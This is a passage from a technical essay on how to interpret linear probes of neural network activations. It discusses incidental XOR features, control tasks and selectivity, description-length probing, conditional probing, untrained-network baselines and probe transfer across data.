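The small dataset is another reason for caution. In a simple model where noise is equally strong in all 5,120 dimensions, if the best possible probe could read the XOR with 84% accuracy, a probe that uses the difference between the two class averages, estimated from 2,400 examples, would score only about 71%. For a strong XOR that the best probe could read with 99.9% accuracy, the estimated probe would still score above 99%. The experiment therefore shows a real difference between the trained and scrambled networks, but it could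 easily have missed a weak XOR in the scrambled one.

Later work on random networks leaves the question open. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that linear classifiers could read certain remainders of a number from a randomly initialised Pythia-160M well above chance. But it also finds that low-order remainders can be read directly from the digits, so the random network may only be passing them along, as the scrambled LLaMA did with the name. A more direct test would repeat Marks's experiment on scrambled and freshly initialised networks with tens of thousands of examples, while varying how many other words change between statements.

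### Newer models

The near-perfect accuracy of XOR probes is a result from early 2024 on LLaMA-2-13B. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, and how the accuracy depends on a model's size or training is largely unknown.

One recent experiment looks at first like a counterexample. Lee and Kondor gave Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m sentences stating whether each of A, B and C was true or false. They trained a linear probe for each letter, all of which worked perfectly, and then tried to compute combinations of the letters from the three probe scores. XOR required a quadratic function of the scores at every layer they tested, and the parity of all three letters required a cubic one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, linear functions achieved 0.42 to 0.48 for parity, quadratic functions at most 0.68, and cubic functions at least 0.999.

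But the combining function received only the three scores, which contain almost nothing except A, B and C themselves, so the design brings back the 75% ceiling. The experiment didn't test whether a linear probe trained on the full activations could find a direction for the XOR that the three probes don't use. It shows only that the XOR, if these models make it readable at all, is not in the scores for the basic features.

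Research on truth and negation has meanwhile produced better evidence about one particular XOR. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses four versions of each fact: plain and true (*AT*), plain and false (*AF*), negated and true (*NT*), negated and false (*NF*). Subtracting the average activations within each pair gives a truth direction for plain statements, *AT* − *AF*, and one for negated statements, *NT* − *NF*. The sum of the two directions stands for truth in general, and their difference is known as the polarity direction. Written out, the difference is

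$$(AT - AF) - (NT - NF) = (AT + NF) - (AF + NT),$$

which separates the cases where exactly one of "true" and "negated" holds from the rest. The polarity direction is therefore a direction for an XOR, the same one as in the last column of the table of city statements.

This XOR can be strong. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along each direction. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% and general truth for about 10%. By the middle layers, general truth accounted for more than polarity. The paper concludes that the model has not yet computed truth in the early layers. For the city statements, a natural reading is that the model first looks up whether the city and the country match and only then takes "not" into account. A truth probe trained only on plain statements can't distinguish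 a match from truth, which would help to explain why Marks's probe transferred so poorly to negated ones.

Usefulness is therefore the best explanation for this pair, and Shah's guess about "not" looks right. Extending that explanation to "Alice" and "not" would be a mistake, because the XOR there is much weaker and has no comparable use.

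## Control tasks, selectivity and other baselines

Judging by probe accuracy alone, LLaMA-2-13B seems to represent the XOR of "Alice" and "not" as well as it represents features it plainly needs. Accuracy means little without a baseline, and researchers have proposed several. Most of them test whether the probe itself computed what its user attributes to the network. An incidental XOR is a different problem, because the network did combine the two features, but the XOR is a by-product.

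### What a probe can fit by itself

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a flat boundary can divide a set of points. Take *N* points in *d* dimensions with no accidental alignments (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). The number of true-or-false labellings that a linear probe can fit without error is

$$2 \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

If *N* is at most *d* + 1, this count equals $2^N$, so every labelling is possible. At *N* = 2(*d* + 1), exactly half of the labellings are possible, and in high dimensions the fraction drops steeply around that point. Marks had 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions, so a linear probe could have fitted any labels, even random ones. It could also have fitted almost any labelling of up to about 10,000 statements. Training accuracy at this size is therefore not evidence that the model represents what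 the labels describe.

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing ones are XOR and its opposite. In three dimensions the formula gives all 16, but only if the four points don't lie in one plane. When an activation is the sum of a part for *a* and a part for *b*, the four cases lie in one plane however many dimensions there are, so the 75% ceiling holds. Unrelated material, such as the name of a city, moves individual statements off that plane. A probe can then memorise the XOR of its training statements, but the ceiling still applies to new ones.

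Held-out data is the first safeguard against memorisation, but it works less well for properties of words, because most words in a test set also occur in the training set.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can gain from such repetition. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using newspaper text with 45 different tags. A probe could do well at this by learning a list in which "walk" is a verb and "table" a noun. For their control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word, with the same frequencies as the real tags. Every occurrence of the word keeps that tag, whatever the sentence. They then trained a second probe of the same kind on the random tags and defined

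$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe can learn the random tags only by memorising the tag for each word. Its accuracy can be at most the share of test words that appeared in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
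| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units was nearly as accurate on randomly assigned ones. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and a penalty on large weights all raised selectivity for parts of speech. Dropout, the most popular way of regularizing probes at the time, did not reliably raise it.

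Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise rather than from encoding grammar better.

The probes with a hidden layer often tagged the middle word of "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that such a probe detects the final "s" and the proper noun separately and then combines them itself. A probe with hidden units can also compute the XOR of two features *a* and *b* when the network has not. It could do so with high accuracy and high selectivity, because two ReLU units are enough to compute an XOR but far too few to memorise random tags for thousands of words. A linear probe can't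 compute an XOR, so if it reads one on balanced data, the network must have computed it.

### Why an incidental XOR passes

The control score depends on the inputs, the kind of probe and how common each label is, but not on which feature the real labels describe. In Marks's data, "Alice", "not" and their XOR are each true half of the time, so a single control task would work for all three. If linear probes for all three scored 99% and the control probe scored 55%, each would have a selectivity of 44 percentage points. For equally common features on the same inputs, selectivity always gives the same ranking as accuracy.

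A control task consists of unrelated facts, so knowing the random tag of "walk" doesn't help predict the tag of "table". An XOR of two decodable features is a rule that holds for every city, so a probe that has learned it from statements about Calgary can apply it to statements about Oslo. The XOR is arbitrary only in the sense that nothing requires it, whereas control labels are arbitrary because no rule connects them. High accuracy with high selectivity shows that the probe has found a regularity in the activations, but not whether training put it there for a purpose.

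Papers often conclude more than this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes selectivity as isolating the contribution of linguistic knowledge that the model encodes. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take high selectivity to show that the model genuinely encodes the property. Both readings are reasonable if memorisation is the only alternative explanation, but there is a second alternative when a network computes in superposition.

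### Control tasks in recent practice

Selectivity is harder to interpret than its definition suggests, even as a test for memorisation. Hewitt and Liang assume that random labels are unrelated to the network, so the control score measures the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method replaces the separate classifier with a prompt, and scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

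Cover's result implies that if a word had the same activation every time it occurred, a linear probe on *d*-dimensional activations could fit any true-or-false labelling of *d* + 1 words and nearly any labelling of up to about twice that number. That is about 2,000 words with 1,000 dimensions and about 10,000 with 5,120. The fit would carry over to the test set because the same words appear there. Real activations vary with context, which makes memorising harder, but a wider network should still tend to lower the selectivity of the same probe on the same vocabulary, even if nothing about the concept has changed.

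Selectivity can be negative. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes for 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. Two of the properties were dependency length, the distance between a word and the word it grammatically depends on, and dependency depth, the number of such steps to the sentence's main word. At all 19 points, probes for both did worse than probes for random labels. Wang and colleagues explain that a word is easy to recognise from the residual stream, while length and depth depend mostly on the rest of the sentence. The selectivity of both rose steadily during training, so the negative values are poor evidence that the models had learned nothing about sentence structure. Hewitt and Liang (2019) had earlier found slightly negative selectivity for a probe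 with one hidden layer, which scored 92.3% on grammatical dependencies and 93.0% on the control task. Their control task was easy because each word followed one of only three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last.

Five of the other properties in the 2026 study are statistics about how common a token or sequence of tokens is, and for these, selectivity errs in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues kept the tokens or sequences in the test set out of the training set, so a control probe learns nothing that helps it on the test set and does worse than always predicting the average. Its score is therefore negative, and subtracting it makes selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

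Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, probed language models for how often a given letter occurs in a word, such as "p" in "apple". They dropped the control task because no word appeared in both their training and test data. Memorising individual words would not help a probe on the test set, so its control accuracy would be at chance and selectivity would only be accuracy minus chance. This argument holds for whole words but not for related ones. A probe that has memorised "apple" may still get "apples" right, because the two words probably have similar activations and contain the same number of *p*s.

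No control task of this kind addresses the possibility that the probes used by Datta and colleagues did the counting. A count is a sum, so if the activations carry separate features for a "p" in second place and a "p" in third place, a linear probe can add them. Datta and colleagues found that the models answered little better than chance, and concluded that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it. The probes' accuracy would fit equally well with models that represent how words are spelled but never count the letters.

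A more useful control tests for a particular shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from language models as they reasoned step by step, and copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They called an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly, and trained linear probes to predict which activations would be. The probes ranked a random recovering activation above a random failing one 84% of the time in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 80% of the time in Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over 25 tasks. But activations from early in the reasoning recover more often, so a probe could beat the 50% expected from guessing by using only an activation's position.

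Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore made two sets of control labels. In one, all activations at the same position shared a random label. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position, so a probe could learn only each position's true success rate.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| One random label per position | 0.62 | 0.60 |
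| Shuffled within each position | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The probe did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones in all 50 combinations of model and task, so position explains little of its success. This control works because it was designed to test a specific alternative, that the probe reads position instead of the target. For an incidental XOR, the alternative is that the network makes many functions of its features readable, and a control would have to measure whether it does.

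### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Easily learned labels compress well. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on them, use the predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With *K* possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

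$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels } t_i + 1 \text{ to } t_{i+1}),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples gives to the next block. A second version adds up the cost of transmitting the probe's weights and the cost of correcting its errors. The two versions gave similar results.

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's task with a large probe that had two hidden layers. The lengths below are in thousands of bits and come from the version of their method that transmits the probe's weights. Transmitting the labels without any learning would take about 5,100.

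| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single words) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags still take more bits to encode. Description length therefore distinguishes tags that follow a rule from tags that must be memorized, even with a probe that would have been rejected for low selectivity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, still uses the method.

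XOR labels also follow a rule, so they will compress far better than random labels. Description length may still help identify incidental XORs, because they tend to be faint, and faint features take more examples to learn. In the earlier simple model, with equal noise in 5,120 dimensions and a probe based on the two class averages, the probe is almost perfect after 16 examples if the averages lie 20 standard deviations apart. If they lie 6 apart, it scores about 69% after 16 examples, 83% after 64, 95% after 256 and 99% after 1,024. With thousands of training examples, accuracy looks perfect for both features, but the online code is longer for the faint one because every early mistake adds to its length. The version that counts weights should show a similar difference, since the XOR readout in Newgas's small network needed much larger weights than the readout for a plain input.

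This suggests that the feature is faint, but a model can use a faint feature or carry a strong one that it no longer needs. There is also no natural length above which a feature should count as incidental.

### Information beyond a baseline

Bits can also measure what the activation adds to something simpler. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, which showed that activations hold no more information about a sentence than the sentence itself, proposes comparing the activation *R* with a reduced version of it, *c*(*R*), such as the identity of the word without its context. The gain for a feature *T* is

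$$G = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R),$$

where *H* stands for the uncertainty about *T* that remains, in bits. For parts of speech, the estimated gain of BERT's activations over single words was positive in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations it was positive in every language analysed, but BERT contained at most 12% more information than the words alone. (The true gain can never be negative. The estimates can, because they come from imperfect probes.) The paper interprets these figures as facts about language, namely how much the context of a word matters for each task, and not about what BERT has learned.

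The same formula applies to an XOR if *c*(*R*) consists of the two features *a* and *b*. These determine their XOR, so no uncertainty remains and the gain is zero. That would flag the incidental XOR, but it would also flag every other function of *a* and *b*, including an AND on which the whole model depends. Information in this sense does not account for how hard something is to compute, and combining features is most of what a network does.

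*Conditional probing* (2021) takes computational difficulty into account by limiting what the probes can compute. It trains one probe on the baseline alone and another of the same kind on the baseline together with the activation, and reports how much lower the second probe's loss is. Suppose the baseline is again *a* and *b*, with all four cases equally common. A linear probe on the baseline can do no better than assign the XOR a probability of ½, for a loss of one bit. Adding activations from which a linear probe can read the XOR brings the loss close to zero. The gain is therefore close to one bit, the maximum for any true-or-false feature.

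If the baseline also includes the product of *a* and *b*, the linear probe can compute the XOR from the baseline alone and the gain falls to zero, again for every function of the two. The comparison with *a* and *b* alone is still worth making, because a gain of nearly one bit shows that the network has combined the two features nonlinearly. However, that gain doesn't distinguish useful XORs from incidental ones.

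### Untrained networks and plain text

Another common baseline is an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through one, and a linear probe on its output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, nearly the same as the 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. The gap in selectivity was larger, with 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer. The accuracy gap was also larger on the harder task of predicting grammatical dependencies, with 79.9% for the untrained network and 84.5% for the second layer.

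In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) warn that probing and several other methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis appeared to find responses to human social situations in a dead salmon. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes.

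An untrained network is one such alternative, but it accounts only for XORs that random mixing produces. Marks's XOR passed this test on the weight-shuffled LLaMA, but by-products of training would pass it too, because training produces them. The baseline can also count against a feature that matters. Probes could read "not" from the shuffled LLaMA, but this does not show that the trained model ignores negation.

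Some researchers compare the probe with a classifier given only the text. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, gave 16 language models a question with five documents and probed for whether the documents answered it, failed to answer it or contradicted each other. Logistic regression on weighted word counts reached 36% accuracy, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while linear probes reached 69% to 91%. So the probes used information that word counts alone do not supply. Such a comparison can also make a result less impressive. Wang and colleagues probed for whether the next verb would be singular or plural and reached 93%. Guessing the more common form gives 67%, but guessing from the last word before the verb gives 85%.

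A classifier on word counts adds up separate contributions from "Alice" and "not", so like any additive readout, it can get at most 75% accuracy on the XOR. A probe for the XOR would easily score higher. If the classifier could also use pairs of words, it would get the XOR right every time, and the comparison would have the same problem as conditional probing.

None of these baselines accounts for what the model does with the activation, but Wang and colleagues' main measure, Concept Energy, does. It calculates what share of the gradient of the model's prediction loss lies along the probe's directions, compares this with the share along random directions, and subtracts the result for a control probe. If small changes along an XOR's readout made no difference to the model's next-token prediction, the XOR's Concept Energy should be low. But the XOR's readout may well contain the readout for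 an AND that the model's predictions depend on, and then the loss would still be sensitive to changes along it. Wang and colleagues warn against citing the measure as evidence that a model uses a concept.

### A panel of arbitrary functions

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a random label. A small change would make it a control for incidental functions, with a random label for each combination of features that probes can already read. These labels would follow a rule, as an XOR does, but one that nobody has reason to expect in the network.

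With three features, such as "in French", "mentions a dog" and "is a question", there are eight combinations and 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. If the activations were purely additive, linear probes could get only seven of the 35 completely right. Three of these are the features themselves, and the other four are majority votes, such as "at least two of the three", some with features reversed. Linear probes can get the remaining 28, which include the three XORs of pairs and the parity of all three, completely right only if the network has combined features nonlinearly. The average accuracy on those 28 measures how well linear probes can read arbitrary functions of the features from a layer.

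To judge a particular XOR, one could do the following:

1. Choose perhaps 20 features that linear probes read well, including the two that make up the target.
2. For each of the 190 pairs, collect texts in which all four combinations are equally common.
3. Train a probe for each XOR on the same layer, with the same number of examples and the same penalty on weights.
4. See where the target falls among the 190 scores.

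A target needs a special explanation if it scores well above the rest, but not if it falls in the middle of the range, since the network makes XORs of that quality from almost any features. The probes take little compute because they are logistic regressions on stored activations, and most of the work is finding balanced texts.

Accuracy is probably the wrong score for this purpose, because Marks's probes did about equally well on an XOR with an obvious use and on one without. Salience, or accuracy after a few dozen training examples, would make differences easier to detect. Some evidence suggests that salience would differ, since the direction for "not" XOR "true" can be strong in early layers, whereas the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was faint. The comparison should also use similar pairs of features, because the XOR of two prominent features is likely to be more readable than that of two obscure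 ones.

The panel does not depend on guessing correctly which features are basic. Someone who treated stone colour as basic in the Othello network would count "belongs to the player about to move" as an XOR. But linear probes read this feature so well that it would presumably stand out from the other XORs, as it should.

Nobody seems to have used such a panel as a baseline for probes on a language model. Marks tested only a handful of XORs, too few to show what is typical. The nearest precedent is a neuroscience study, *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernardi et al., 2020), which recorded neurons in monkeys during a task with eight conditions. It trained linear decoders on all 35 ways to split the conditions into two equal groups, and used their average accuracy as a measure of how many arbitrary functions could be read from the neurons.

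A high rank would not prove that the model uses the XOR. If the model strongly represents the AND of two features, as it probably does for "Michael" and "Jordan", their XOR will probably also rank near the top. Comparison with the panel can show that an XOR is no more readable than arbitrary ones, but it can't distinguish a useful XOR from a by-product of another important computation.

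## Transfer to new data and the geometry around a probe direction

The baselines so far test a probe on the kind of data it was trained on. Another check is to test the probe, without retraining, on a different kind of data. If a sentiment probe trained on film reviews also works on reviews of kitchen equipment, it presumably detects something more general than a quirk of film reviews. Marks doubted that models make arbitrary XORs readable, mainly because such XORs should, in theory, make this kind of transfer impossible.

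### Why probes ought to fail

Let *a* be "the review is positive" and *b* "the review is about a product", so that *b* is false in every film review. Marks's argument then has five steps:

1. The model makes *a*, *b* and their XOR linearly readable, along three perpendicular directions.
2. Activations vary equally along all three.
3. While *b* is false, the XOR always has the same value as *a*, so the training labels fit both equally well.
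4. Logistic regression uses both signals, and the probe direction is an even mixture of the two.
5. Where *b* is true, the XOR has the opposite value to *a*. The two halves of the mixture cancel, and accuracy falls to 50%.

Probes often transfer reasonably well to new data, and Marks's own truth probe worked on Bob's statements after training on Alice's. But the argument here applies to any *b*, so it implies that any systematic difference between training and test data should ruin any probe. Some step in the argument had to be wrong, and the first step had just held up in an experiment designed to refute it.

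People who train probes already worry about features that correlate with the target. But *b* is constant in the training data, so it correlates with nothing there and would normally be harmless. Shah replied that this was still an ordinary spurious correlation, between *a* and the XOR. Marks accepted the description but thought the practical problem was worse, because a careful researcher can balance a dataset for a feature such as "true according to Alice", but not for arbitrary functions of everything the model tracks.

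The second step is the weak one, as a small calculation shows. Code each feature as +1 for true and −1 for false, which makes the XOR equal to −*ab*. Let $v_a$, $v_b$ and $v_x$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let *s* be the strength of the XOR relative to the basic features:

$$h = a\,v_a + b\,v_b + s\,(-ab)\,v_x.$$

With *b* fixed at −1, the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation points along $v_a + s\,v_x$. This is also the best probe direction if noise is equally strong in every direction. The probe's score is then

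$$(v_a + s\,v_x)\cdot h = a - s^2 ab,$$

which is $a(1 + s^2)$ on the training data and $a(1 - s^2)$ where *b* is true. The strength enters twice, because a faint XOR contributes less to the activation and also gets less weight in the probe. With *s* = 1 the test score is zero, as Marks predicted. With *s* = 0.5 it is 0.75*a*, against 1.25*a* in training, so without noise every answer is still right.

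With noise, the smaller margin costs some accuracy. The table assumes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

| *s* | Score for a positive review, *b* false | Same, *b* true | Accuracy, *b* false | Accuracy, *b* true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.75 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
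| 1 | 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 50.0% |

A stronger XOR improves accuracy on held-out film reviews but makes transfer worse, so you can't detect the transfer problem from the usual held-out score. If *b* is true in half of the training data, the XOR no longer differs on average between positive and negative reviews. The probe then does not use it and scores 97.7% everywhere.

### One difference or many

If the only XORs represented are those of pairs of features, a single systematic difference between the training data and new data need not make the probe fail, although Marks argued that it would, however many features there are. Suppose ten background features are constant in training, each has an XOR with *a*, and all the directions are equally strong. The probe then adds up eleven signals that agree, *a* itself and the ten XORs. If one background feature changes, one signal flips, and the score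 drops only from 11 to 9.

Complete failure requires the XOR of *a* with every combination of the ten background features, all equally strong. Together with *a* itself that makes 1,024 signals, and changing any one background feature flips exactly half of them. Shah expected XORs of many features to be fainter than XORs of two, and a model does not have enough dimensions to make all of them separable anyway. If every extra feature in an XOR multiplies its strength by *s*, each change between training and test data multiplies the probe's score by

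$$\frac{1 - s^2}{1 + s^2}.$$

For *s* = 0.5, this factor is 0.6, so three changes leave about 22% of the original score. Transfer should therefore get steadily worse as the new data differ in more ways, which Marks described as typical.

### Why the basic features would be stronger

Shah responded to the argument by saying that basic features are more salient than XORs, which means that *s* is well below 1 in the calculation. This fits Marks's data, where the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was faint, and *Compressed Computation*, where XOR readouts needed large weights.

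Shah also wondered whether a probe might drop the XOR once *a* was twice as strong. In the calculation, the probe still gives the XOR half as much weight as *a* at *s* = 0.5, and with noise the transfer accuracy is about seven points lower than it would be without the XOR. So the argument still supports varying as much as possible in a probe's training data, including features that seem unrelated to the target.

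Marks accepted that a difference in salience would help but found it unclear why a model should have one. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a partial answer. It compares the direction that separates the two values of *a* when *b* is false with the direction that separates them when *b* is true. In the example, these directions are $v_a + s\,v_x$ and $v_a - s\,v_x$, and the cosine of the angle between them is again $(1 - s^2)/(1 + s^2)$. The paper's formula for the error of a transferred probe gives the accuracies in the last column of the table.

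They then solve for how this angle changes during training. In a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, the final value of $s^2$ is the geometric mean of its values in the inputs and in the training targets. If the targets depend on *a* and on *b* but never on their combination, $s^2$ goes to zero, however strong the XOR was in the inputs. The result is weaker for ReLU networks, where, under some simplifying assumptions, it holds only if the XOR is no stronger in the inputs than the basic features. So training on tasks whose targets depend on the basic features separately tends to make those features stronger than their XOR. Yang and colleagues expect the targets in next-word prediction to contain more of the combined component.

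The nonlinearity has the opposite effect. For very wide layers, Yang and colleagues prove that ReLU-like functions never bring the two directions closer together and generally push them further apart. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model, by replacing the nonlinearity in the last block of neurons before the measured activation with the identity function. The two directions came closer together for all 18 bilingual concepts tested, such as English versus Spanish. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. The effect may be small partly because the residual stream also contains the output of all the earlier layers, which were not modified.

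### What else varies besides the probed feature

The XOR is only one thing that can vary in the activations alongside a probed feature. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ask in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* how much of the total variation the probed features account for. They start from the theory of random features, which explains why linear probes can succeed on untrained networks.

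Suppose a property $z(x)$ of the input can be written as an average over all possible random neurons, each multiplied by some weight. A layer of *d* random neurons is a sample from that population, and a weighted average over the sample estimates the full average in the same way that an opinion poll estimates a vote. For *k* properties, the expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{k K^2 R^2}{d},$$

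where *K* is the largest output a neuron can have and *R* measures how large the weights need to be. Doubling the number of neurons halves this bound. Properties that change smoothly with the input have a small *R*, while jagged ones need large weights and many more neurons. The theorem of Hänni and colleagues about random layers is a relative of this one, for ANDs of sparse features.

Good decoding is therefore compatible with very different geometries. At one extreme is what Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, in which the activation is

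$$f(x) = W z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $\mu$ is a constant and the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the probed properties *z* and varies much less than $Wz$ does. At the other extreme, *z* is readable but almost all the variation is in the remainder. For example, take an activation with 100 equally strong, independent directions, two of which carry the probed properties. A probe reads both perfectly, although they make up only 2% of the variance.

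Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to tell these apart. Reverse predictivity runs the regression backwards and measures how much of the activations' variance the probed properties can predict. Spectral concentration takes the k directions along which the activations vary most, where k is the number of independent properties, and measures how much of the variation along each direction is linear in the properties. The third test is transfer to data of another kind.

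They first tried these on a small simulated network with two properties. Untrained networks with about 100 neurons or more were as decodable as trained ones. At 1,024 neurons, however, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for a trained one, and 0.99 for one trained with a strong penalty on its weights. They argue that reading a property off a weak direction takes large weights, so the penalty makes training move the property onto strong directions. This is another possible reason features a network has to output would be more salient than incidental ones.

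The main experiment uses DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. The inputs are simple drawings of four people and two animals, whose positions give 12 numbers to decode. Each layout can be drawn in two styles, one with a dolphin and a turtle and the other with two horses. The first three rows below use the model's summary vector for the whole image, and the last two use the average over image patches.

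| Test | Trained DINOv3 | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of positions explained by the probe | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The 0.33 understates the untrained copy's performance because the probe's weight penalty was too strong for its small activations. With a better-chosen penalty, it reached 0.66. The gap in reverse predictivity did not depend on the penalty. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that training adds real structure but leaves DINOv3 far from a linear world model of these positions. Within the DINOv3 family, the positions could be decoded better from larger models, but they accounted for a smaller share of those models' variance.

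Some of their other results make the tests harder to interpret. A linear probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, explained 99.5% of the variance in the positions, more than the probe on DINOv3 did. Reverse predictivity for the pixels was 0.17, about the same as for the trained model. The results on dSprites, a standard set of simple shapes against a plain background, show that high reverse predictivity is not evidence of learning. The untrained copy had a reverse predictivity of 0.61, against 0.09 for the trained model, although it was much worse at decoding. The position and size of the shape account for much of the variation in the pixels of such images, and therefore also in the activations of an untrained network that stays close to its input.

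The transfer result also needs qualifying, because correlation ignores scale and the probes' raw predictions were useless in the other style. Once rescaled on half of the new data, predictions from the probes on DINOv3's summary vector explained 16% and 31% of the variance in the two directions of transfer, compared with 1–2% for the untrained copies. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, probes on the untrained copy transferred almost as well as those on the trained model (0.31 against 0.34). An untrained ResNet-50 did better than the trained one, though Kutluozen and colleagues exclude that network from their counts because of how its untrained copy normalises activations.

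They acknowledge that reverse predictivity and spectral concentration underrate features that are sparse, faint or in superposition. A feature that is on in half of all inputs has a variance of 0.25, while one that is on in 1% has a variance of about 0.01, even if both move the activation equally far when they are on. We would therefore expect a low score both for an incidental XOR and for a rare feature that the model relies on heavily. Features that lie along a curve also score low. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) found that Llama 2-7b encodes the release years of songs, films and books along a curve that bends through several dimensions, and that moving activations along this curve influenced the years the model gave.

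### Testing on conditions the probe has never seen

Neuroscientists developed a more systematic form of the transfer test. In the eight-condition experiment by Bernardi and colleagues, monkeys saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. The rules that set the correct response and reward for each image switched between two contexts without any signal, so the monkeys had to work out which context they were in. The researchers trained a linear decoder to read context from neural activity in some conditions, such as the rewarded trials, and tested it on the others. They averaged the decoder's performance over all such splits and called the result cross-condition generalisation performance.

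With four conditions, Bernardi and colleagues distinguish several arrangements of the average activations:

- At random positions in a space with enough dimensions, a decoder can separate any two conditions from the other two, but what it learns does not transfer.
- In two clusters, one for each context, context transfers perfectly but is the only thing one can decode.
- On the corners of a square, context and reward both transfer, but their XOR is not decodable.
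- On a distorted square, with the corners pushed out of the plane, everything is decodable and both basic features can still transfer well.

The equation for *h* above describes a distorted square, since the XOR term raises two opposite corners and lowers the other two. When *s* is again 0.5 and the noise is reduced to a standard deviation of 0.2, a probe for the XOR trained on all four cases is 99.4% accurate. A probe for *a* trained only where *b* is false is 99.96% accurate where *b* is true. So Marks's near-perfect XOR probes are consistent with the successful transfer from Alice to Bob. Bernardi and colleagues found the same combination in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex, where several variables transferred and many arbitrary groupings were also decodable.

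The test can also separate the XOR from the basic features, which selectivity could not do because ordinary probes read both almost perfectly. A probe for the XOR trained on data where *a* is false mostly reads *b*, because the XOR equals *b* there and *b* is the stronger signal. Where *a* is true, the XOR is the opposite of *b*, so with the numbers above the probe gets nearly every case wrong, whereas a probe for a basic feature transfers.

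Under this test, the stronger feature counts as basic. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the XOR of "true" and "negated" accounted for nearly four times as much variation at layer 7 as truth did, which puts $s^2$ at nearly 4. A truth probe trained on plain statements should therefore get most negated statements wrong at that layer, but most of them right by the middle layers, where truth is stronger. It would be odd to conclude that truth was an accidental by-product at layer 7, since the test describes the geometry of one layer and that geometry can change between layers.

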